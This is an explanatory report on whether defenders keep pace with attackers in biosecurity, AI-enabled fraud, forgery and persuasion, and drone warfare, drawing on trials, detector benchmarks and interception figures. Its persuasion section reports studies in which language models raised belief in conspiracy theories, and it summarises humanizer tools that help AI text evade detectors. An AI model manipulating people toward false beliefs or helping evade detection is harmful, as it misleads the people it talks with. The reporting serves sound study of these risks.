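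The defenders' better access to tools may not last. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Defenders can use open tools as well, so these figures measure the tools' availability, not which side gains more from them.

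### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of the idea that attackers can fail and try again. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. From 1990 to 1995 it tried to make and use biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, these weapons killed nobody. After one release in Tokyo in 1993, neighbors complained of a bad smell. Scientists later found that the cult had spread a strain too weak to cause serious disease.

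*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security report by Richard Danzig and colleagues, draws on interviews with former members of the cult. It found problems at several stages of the cult's biological weapons program, including obtaining a dangerous strain, producing it and spreading it. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

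Aum had the tolerance for failure that Aveggio and colleagues describe, partly because the Japanese police hesitated to investigate a religious organization, but five years of retries still weren't enough. Trying again helps only if the attackers can work out what went wrong, and Aum's members couldn't easily ask outside experts without giving themselves away. People worry about AI partly because it could give such a group private advice on its mistakes.

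One group's incompetence offers only limited reassurance about others. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

### Trials with novices

Researchers have tried to measure uplift, the increase in what such people can do with AI over what they could do with other available tools.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of work in the summer of 2025. The tasks resembled parts of the process of making a virus, but used harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only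 the internet. Staff gave neither group any technical instruction, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change a result this close. Experts had forecast 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. Because so few participants in either group completed all three tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

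The results were clearer for smaller steps, with the AI group doing better at 21 of the 22 that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

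Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by watching and doing. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. They reread the AI group's conversations and notebooks for a task that began with choosing the right materials from a list, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 people who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

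If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose well may also be better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial's main result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Trials on computers and on paper

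AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble with safeguards.

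The commentary *Novice Uplift?* reports accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were wrong even with AI. The ratio of these rounded figures is 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, so that part of the result depends on very few people.

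Amazon ran a larger trial of planning, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 527 non-experts to write plans for a fictional villain's attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The biology part had 139 participants, each with at least one relevant college course but no degree in the subject. Some planned with an unreleased AI model, some with an ordinary search engine, and some with the search engine and then the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had influenced.

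The study found material uplift only for radiological weapons. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. This standard makes false alarms unlikely, but it could miss a model that helps only people who start from nothing. For biology, the experts gave plans made with AI an average chance of about 7% of delivering the weapon and 2.6% of causing mass casualties. The scores are expert opinions, because nobody could carry out the plans.

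The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, a model people could already use, instead of with the internet alone. As in other tests of marginal risk, a model can give novices a lot of help and still pass if an earlier model already did. The trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

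All of these trials tested beginners, who may not be the people to worry about most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases Anthropic published in September in which scientists used its model Claude for worrying research. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak barrier, since ordinary laboratory skills may be enough for some kinds of misuse. Hong's results give this some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher.

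### From one task to a whole attack

Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Real attackers would have to obtain both without attracting attention. They would also have to combine the steps, produce enough of the agent, deliver it and avoid the police. Gupta and colleagues included most of these stages, but only on paper.

Small effects at each stage of an attack could compound. Suppose an attack has five stages and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each, for an overall chance of 0.03%. If AI makes success at every stage 1.4 times as likely, as Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical task, the overall chance rises to 0.17%, more than five times as high. Their interval is wide enough that the effect on the whole attack could be anything from a reduction of more than three-quarters to a 120-fold increase.

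On the other hand, AI may not help at every stage. If novices succeed at one stage only 2% of the time, and AI makes no difference there, their overall chance of success can't exceed 2%, however good the AI's advice is on the other stages. The trials would be more informative if they identified which stages stay hard even with AI.

### Screening DNA orders

More data is available on defense than on offense, because health agencies already collect much of it for natural outbreaks. The earliest defense is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer before shipping.

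Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen their orders, and the group has estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's capacity. This figure measures coverage, not how many dangerous orders the screening catches. If companies with 80% of the market caught 95% of the dangerous orders they received, they would stop 76% of all dangerous orders, assuming attackers chose companies at random. But an attacker could avoid the check by finding a company that doesn't screen. Extending the existing checks to every company would address this problem, but improving the software to catch 99% would not.

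Screening in the United States has depended largely on companies' goodwill, and Gounder criticizes gaps in screening and in the federal rules for risky research. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a related proposal to limit who can see the biological data most open to misuse. Such limits, like restrictions on publishing dual-use research, could slow legitimate science.

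### How much a late warning costs

Once a contagious agent is spreading, the most important number is how long it takes for someone to notice. Early in an outbreak, before immunity or changes in behavior slow it down, the number of cases after *t* days is roughly

starting cases × 2^(*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the number of days in which cases double. Suppose there are 100 cases when a good surveillance system could first detect the outbreak, and cases double every seven days. If health officials detect it four weeks late, there are 1,600 cases. The table shows how many times larger an outbreak becomes for different delays.

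| Delay in detection | Cases double every 3 days | Every 7 days | Every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 weeks | 25 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 4 weeks | 645 times | 16 times | 4 times |

Detecting an outbreak a week earlier prevents far more cases when it spreads fast than when it spreads slowly. Slowing the spread therefore also reduces the harm from late detection. If an outbreak has 100 cases, and masks and clean air lengthen its doubling time from seven days to 14, a four-week delay in detection adds 300 cases instead of 1,500.

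Under the 7-1-7 target, public health agencies aim to detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, report it within one day and begin an effective response within another seven. Bochner and colleagues (2023) checked 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in five countries against the target. Health workers detected roughly half of them within a week, but all three deadlines were met for only about a quarter. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) reports that outbreaks in 2025, including those of Ebola, mpox and measles, showed persistent weaknesses in early detection.

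Natural outbreaks may be an easy test, since nobody is trying to hide them. RAND has studied a "silent" scenario in which a disease infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. Clinics would have nothing to report, so detection would depend on routinely testing people or their surroundings for unfamiliar pathogens. AI may help with detection. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects it to spot unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health records that nobody currently reads together.

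### A vaccine in 100 days

The first Covid vaccine to complete large trials received approval in Britain about 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days after a pandemic threat is identified. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tracks progress in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). According to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical Risk Is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*, the Secretariat considers the goal out of reach in many regions.

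Design takes very little of this time. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that scientists can design a countermeasure within hours of sequencing a pathogen, while detection and deployment are harder. If design takes two days of a 326-day process, an AI that does it instantly saves less than 1% of the total time. AI would have to speed up testing, manufacturing or distribution to make a large difference. Governments can also prepare, for example by testing vaccines against related viruses and keeping factories ready.

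Even 100 days is a long time for an outbreak that nobody slows down. If cases double every seven days, 100 cases would become about two million in that time. With a doubling time of 14 days, they would become about 14,000. The 100 days also begin only when someone identifies the threat, so any delay in detection adds to them, and the first doses produced won't be enough to protect a whole country. Even with a fast vaccine, other measures are therefore needed to slow the disease in the meantime.

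### Stocks of protective equipment

Masks can do that if there are enough of them. In March 2020, US health officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) in a severe year-long pandemic. The national stockpile held about 1% of that.

The number of days a stock would last is more informative than its size. If 20 million essential workers each used one disposable respirator a day, 35 million would last less than two days, and they would need two billion for 100 days. With reusable respirators, they would need one per worker, which would cost $600 million at an assumed price of $30 each, plus replacement filters. A stock count doesn't measure whether the masks fit or how quickly workers could get them, so planners would still have to check both.

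### One release or one barrier

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a lasting advantage in biology because engineered pathogens copy themselves and do much of their damage before anyone can develop a defense, and many viruses still have no cure. On this view, an attacker needs to succeed only once, because a single release could reach everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology, but *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes him as saying that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

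The opposing argument is that one defense can work against many of the airborne pathogens an attacker might choose, because a good filter catches particles whatever genes they carry. Defenders therefore don't need a separate mask for each of the 1,500 known pathogens, or to know which one they face. Bengio and colleagues likewise think that reducing indoor transmission could probably lower biological risks at least partly, whether or not AI is involved.

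The protection needed to stop an outbreak depends on how contagious the disease is. Suppose each case infects three others on average. An outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below one, so defenders have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections. If masks halve transmission, even universal use leaves each case infecting 1.5 others. If clean indoor air halves the remaining transmission, the number falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. With clean air everywhere, people would need to wear masks for just over two-thirds of their contacts to make the outbreak shrink.

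Barriers that fall short of this still help. In a common model of early outbreaks, the chance that a single case leads to no lasting outbreak is 1 divided by the average number of people each case infects. If barriers reduce that average from 3 to 1.5, the chance rises from one in three to two in three. But if an attacker infects ten people separately, the chance that all ten chains of infection die out is under 2% even with those barriers, so partial barriers protect much better against a small release than a large one.

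The strongest objection is that people put on masks only after someone has raised the alarm, and a disease that spreads unnoticed could be widespread by then. Air filters avoid this problem if they are already running, but most buildings don't have them, and they do little for people who share a bed or a meal. Barriers also do much less against diseases that spread through food, water or insects. Common-cause failures can affect barriers too, since a public that distrusts its government may refuse masks, tests and vaccines all at once.

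The barrier argument is at least easier to test than the claim it is meant to rebut. Nobody can measure how often a catastrophic attack would succeed, but a school district can install air filters in half of its classrooms and count how many children in each group catch colds and flu. The trial would probably understate the benefit, because children in both groups also catch infections at home, but the result should carry over fairly well to an engineered virus that spreads through the air in the same way.

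## Can defenders keep up with AI fraud, forgery and persuasion?

Many defenses against fraud work only if someone recognizes the fake, whereas an air filter stops viruses that nobody has identified. For forgery, Tom Cunningham distinguishes cases where the defender can check the thing itself from cases where the defender can check only its appearance. This resembles his distinction between vulnerabilities that defenders can fix and those they can only monitor.

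Suppose a wool merchant and a buyer both have an AI system that grades wool perfectly. If the merchant keeps improving the wool until it passes, the buyer gets good wool, which is all the buyer wanted, so better AI helps the buyer. Now suppose a forger and a bank both have an AI system that judges whether a letter looks like a certain customer's work. The forger can keep revising the letter until it passes, but it is still a forgery. If the imitation is perfect, the bank can't tell from the wording alone who wrote it.

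Forgers can benefit long before their imitations are perfect. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and a forger can privately test 20 independent versions against it, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes.

Cunningham calls the theory very loose. He guesses that AI will help offense in deepfakes and targeted phishing, but help defense in removing posts that break a platform's rules, because the violation is in the post itself. His argument about forgery describes what happens once imitation is perfect, so how well it applies today depends on how close current AI is to that point.

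### AI-written text

In 2025, good detectors could still easily recognize AI writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four AI models. The study also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detection. The first two columns of figures use the same cutoff score for every detector.

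| Detector | Human text flagged as AI | AI text missed | AI text missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | Low |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | Around 50% or more in most categories |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | About 5% for long texts, up to 21% for short ones |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | 0.5–2% | High |

RoBERTa missed little of the original AI text only because it labeled almost all text as AI-written. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most writers are honest. Suppose 500 of 10,000 student essays are AI-written, and a detector misses 2% of those and wrongly flags 0.7% of the rest. It catches 490 essays and falsely accuses about 67 students, so roughly one accusation in eight is wrong.

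Jabarian and Imas expected an arms race, and a later test by the research group Epoch AI supports them. The test used newer AI models and the detector versions available in June 2026. The three commercial detectors caught almost everything that models wrote from a simple prompt. But when a model first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, which takes no special tool, the detectors missed 10–18% of the results, and 24–29% of those in scientific writing.

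*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports much worse results for scientific abstracts. Over 96% of humanized AI text escaped detection, while Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts that AI had only edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. The studies' results on humanizers conflict, possibly because they used different rewriting tools and kinds of text. Some universities allow AI editing and others don't, so whether flagging an edited abstract is an error depends on the university's rules.

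The low false-alarm rates seem to hold for ordinary English prose. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirms them for GPTZero and Pangram on college application essays written before ChatGPT. But they don't hold for every language. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one public detector flagged 81% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated.

### Fake images, audio and video

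Deepfake detectors, which look for media that AI has created or altered to pass as real, do much worse outside the laboratory. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) took open-source detectors that had done very well on research collections and tested them on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

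| Detector | Research collections | Material in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The best commercial tools correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings. This was a hard test, because people tend to submit items they can't judge themselves. The audio result may be too favorable, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

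Part of the gap comes from outdated training data. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on some of the new material, the best video detector reached 75% accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% by tuning an older method more carefully, almost matching the best commercial image detector.

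But forgers get new tools too. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on clips of people speaking in public, made with seven recent video generators. The detectors had scored 0.76–0.94 on an earlier benchmark but scored 0.44–0.70 on these clips. All nine were trained on a dataset published in 2019, so the result shows how detectors perform when they aren't updated, not the best they could do.

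Accuracy figures can also mislead when most of the test items are fake. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial detection tools on political images and videos from social media. The best tool correctly classified 93.5% of images and 77% of videos, but a program that labeled every video fake would have scored 81.5% on the videos.

People are not reliable detectors either. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people do about as well as chance. In the *DF26* study, people recognized only 52.6% of the fake videos, which Shykula and colleagues call near chance. This somewhat understates their ability, because the same people called only 24% of the genuine videos fake, so they could partly tell the difference. With equal numbers of genuine and fake videos, they would be right about 64% of the time.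 They watched five-second clips without sound, which removed some possible clues.

Newer fakes aren't always harder to spot. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed faces to 524 people. Participants judged about 57% correctly when the fakes came from a 2020 generator, 78% when they came from GPT-5 and 89% when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Images from GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 often look too polished. Forgers can generate many images and use only the most convincing, so the fakes people encounter outside the study may be harder to spot.

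Training people to spot the flaws of a particular generator raised their accuracy on GPT-5 images from 82% to 94%, and Guo and colleagues found no significant decline five months later. People rarely know which generator to suspect when they receive a suspicious photograph, but general training was less dependable. It lowered accuracy on single Stable Diffusion images from 88% to 81%, probably because people learned to look for flaws that those images didn't have.

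People and software could also correct each other's mistakes. In *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, people judged 78% of phone-quality videos correctly and AI detectors 54%. People tended to miss high-quality fakes, while the detectors tended to flag genuine videos as fake, so combining their judgments reduced confident mistakes.

### Phishing and fraud losses

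A deceptive email can succeed by fooling a busy person, even if a forensic tool could detect it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% of those who received personalized emails researched and written entirely by AI clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. In a control group that received generic messages, 12% clicked.

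The groups were small, and the experiment measured clicks on a link, not money lost. It shows that AI can cheaply do an expert's work on each victim, but not that AI writes better phishing emails than experts do. AI also helped the defense, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognizing well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms.

Teaching people to spot such emails seems to help little at work. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) followed more than 19,500 hospital employees through ten simulated attacks over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. Employees reading their email usually aren't looking for a trick, unlike the volunteers who learned to spot fake faces, who knew that some of the faces were fake.

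Official figures show fraud growing quickly, with little of it linked to AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and separately totals the losses in those that mention AI.

| Type of crime | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | AI-related losses in 2025 | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crime | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
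| Investment fraud | $6.6 billion | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2.8 billion | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and similar scams | $672 million | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $406 million | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into paying the wrong account, often by posing as an executive or supplier. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all AI-related losses were new that year, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise. Losses to scammers impersonating officials nearly doubled, though victims rarely mentioned AI.

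These shares are probably too low, because a victim may never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages. If victims recognized AI in only one case in five, its true share of losses would be about 21%. But a fraud reported as involving AI might have succeeded without it. The FBI has no earlier AI total for comparison, and annual figures for 2026 will not be available until next year. The data are not enough to determine how much AI has added to fraud, but they show that fraud has grown a great deal in ways that victims don't connect with AI.

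### Checks that don't require spotting the fake

Defenders can counter forgery by checking something a forger can't imitate. With signed provenance, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographic record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Altering the file breaks the signature, however realistic the result looks. This replaces a question about appearance with one a computer can check, as in Cunningham's wool example.

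The signature shows who signed the file, not whether the scene was staged. A missing signature reveals little as long as most genuine media is unsigned. The record also helps users only if platforms display it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. Lin and colleagues warn that labels may also lead people to trust misleading content that has no label.

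A call-back check, in which an employee who receives a request for money calls the supposed sender on a number already on file, works without any new technology. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee joined a video call with deepfakes of colleagues, and a call to one of those colleagues might have prevented the loss. The check depends on getting the number independently of the request, because a fraudster could answer a number given in the suspicious email.

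There is little controlled evidence about call-backs, but the FBI describes a case in which one worked without anyone having to judge whether the original message looked genuine. A city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account in 2025. The receiving bank had already frozen that account over an earlier theft, so it asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the money.

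That case also shows why payment delays help. Investigators can freeze money only while it is still in an account they can reach. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop thefts totaling $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. The rate would be lower for fraud in general, since the team works on cases with a reported transfer and an account to freeze. The frozen money was only about 3% of all reported losses.

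Freezing is harder when victims pay in cryptocurrency, because there may be no bank to stop the transfer. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 84% of losses from investment fraud but only 3% of losses from business email compromise. Victims of investment fraud may also insist on paying. In a separate operation, the FBI warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% of them hadn't known it was a scam. The agency estimates that these warnings saved $226 million, though nobody can know how much each victim would otherwise have sent.

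Liability rules give banks a reason to build such checks. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into transferring money to fraudsters, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The industry group UK Finance reported that such cases fell 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but losses rose 12%. The rule moves losses from victims to banks, but these figures don't show whether it has reduced total losses, because there is no comparison with what would have happened without it.

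### Persuasion

AI persuasion may not involve forgery. An AI system can change someone's mind even when it openly identifies itself, so neither a detector nor a signature would help.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

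Real campaigns face voters who already have strong opinions. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. These effects are small, but larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements.

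The same kind of conversation can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people each discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

*Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026) tested whether AI can strengthen conspiracy beliefs as well as weaken them. Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without safeguards raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies,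 so the truth has an advantage when whoever controls the model accepts that restriction, which a propagandist wouldn't.

An offense-defense balance is hard to define for persuasion because both sides use the same model in the same way, so a more persuasive model helps both. In software, the intruder is the attacker and the owner is the defender. But when two campaigns use AI to argue about taxes, each may regard the other as the attacker, and no fact settles who is right.

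The balance is easier to define for a specific falsehood, such as a claim that a polling place has closed, because the attacker wants people to believe it and the defender wants them not to. But experiments with paid participants measure only what happens once a conversation with the model begins, not how many people each side reaches. Suppose an attacker convinces a million people, and a correction works on everyone who hears it but reaches only 100,000 of them. Then 900,000 people still believe the claim, even though the two sides are equally persuasive in conversation.

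## Do cheap drones cost more to stop than to send?

In drone warfare, unlike persuasion, it is clear who is attacking, and both sides use weapons that have a price. Analysts compare those prices using the cost-exchange ratio, the cost of stopping one attacking weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. A higher ratio favors offense, unlike Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, in which a higher figure favors defense.

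Russia's main long-range drone in its war on Ukraine has been the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies to its target and explodes. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts its price at $35,000. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, so using one to stop a Shahed gives a cost-exchange ratio of about 114.

Ukraine can also send up a small drone that chases the Shahed and rams it. One model, the Sting, costs around $2,300, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) puts the success rate of interceptor drones above 60%. At 60%, stopping one Shahed takes 1.7 interceptors on average and costs about $3,800, for a ratio of 0.11.

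Phenomenal World (2026) questions the usual Shahed prices, and estimates range from $20,000 to $80,000. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison, because across that range stopping a Shahed with a Patriot costs at least 50 times as much as sending it, and stopping it with an interceptor drone costs at most 0.19 times as much.

Jamming can be cheaper still, because one transmitter can send false navigation signals to many drones. Its effect is hard to measure because Ukraine's monthly totals combine drones stopped by jamming with those stopped by guns, missiles and aircraft. RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* describes Shaheds becoming more resistant to electronic warfare, so jamming has probably become less effective.

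### Faster drones

Interceptor drones had improved Ukraine's air defense by spring 2026. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that the rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March. In May, Russia launched a record 7,503 long-range drones, but the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, found that the number getting through was falling.

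Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds that can fly at 500 km/h or more, compared with about 185 km/h for the propeller version. Most of Ukraine's cheap interceptors could not catch them. Ukrainian officials say Ukraine has since stopped a larger share of the jet-powered drones.

| 2026 | Jet drones stopped | Propeller Shaheds or other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | Not given |
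| October | 66% | 89% |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| Early December | 80% | 95–100% |

The September and December figures come from Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*; the October figures come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine (2026), *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*; and the November figures come from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

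The improvement looks smaller in absolute numbers. Of the 2,730 jets Russia launched in September, about 1,230 got past, or roughly 300 a week. In the late November week, 255 got past. Ukraine was stopping a much larger share by then, but Russia was also launching many more.

Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that jet-powered drones cost several times as much as the older ones. Dividing the price of each type by the share that gets past defenses helps explain why Russia buys the jet-powered ones. The table assumes that a jet-powered drone costs $150,000.

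| Drone | Share stopped | Russia's cost for each one that gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller, $35,000 | 90% | $350,000 |
| Propeller, $35,000 | 95% | $700,000 |
| Jet, $150,000 | 55% | $333,000 |
| Jet, $150,000 | 80% | $750,000 |

At these prices, a jet was a better buy than a propeller drone when defenders intercepted 55% of jets and 95% of propeller drones. If they intercept 80% of jets, the jet is no longer the better buy. The older propeller drones can be good value even when defenders stop nearly all of them. Using data up to December 2024, when about 90% failed, CSIS calculated that Russia paid roughly $350,000 per target struck with these drones, compared with around $1 million with its most cost-effective missile.

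These numbers come mostly from one side in a war, and they don't always agree. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence intercepted over 5,300 aerial targets during large-scale attacks* (2026) reports that Russia used more than 9,000 drones and missiles in July, which implies that Ukraine stopped about 59%. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports 86.8% for drones in the same month. The two figures may cover different weapons. Russia also sends cheap decoys, and an interception rate that includes them may overstate the share of armed drones Ukraine stops. The trend within a single series is therefore more reliable than any one percentage.

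### The Gulf in 2026

Iran sent large numbers of Shahed drones against the Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it in early 2026. The United Arab Emirates had detected 1,422 drones by March 8 and intercepted 1,342 of them, or 94%, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Emirates then stopped publishing the figures needed to calculate a rate.

Analysts quoted in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026) estimated that each interception cost 20 times as much as the drone. At that ratio, and at $35,000 per drone, the Emirates would have spent about $940 million to stop drones worth $47 million, and 80 others still got past. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) concludes that defenders should use large numbers of cheap interceptor drones first and save their best missiles for harder targets.

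It also reports that Kuwait's air defenses mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shot them down. A cost-exchange ratio that counts only interceptors and drones would leave out the three jets.

### What else the ratio leaves out

An interceptor can be worth firing even when it costs more than the drone it destroys. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the US Army air defense officer Peter Mitchell argues that commanders should compare an interceptor's price with the loss it prevents. If a drone has a 25% chance of doing $40 million of damage to a power station, the expected loss from letting it through is $10 million. Firing a $4 million missile to stop it is therefore worthwhile, whatever the drone cost.

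That reasoning works for one drone, but it assumes the defender will have another missile when it needs one. Just Security (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used around 700 in four winter months. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia builds about 3,000 jet drones a month. If Ukraine received a year's output of those missiles and fired one at each jet drone, it would have enough for about six days of Russian production.

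Ukraine would then have no Patriots left for ballistic missiles, which no cheap weapon can stop. It intercepted only 8% of those in recent months, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The main harm from using a Patriot on a drone may therefore be the damage a ballistic missile does later.

Fighter aircraft face similar limits. F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine intercepts, but Fenbert reports that F-16 missiles are scarce. Pilots can save missiles by using cannon and cheap rockets, but the airpower researcher Justin Bronk warns in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026) that hunting drones wears out the aircraft at an unsustainable rate.

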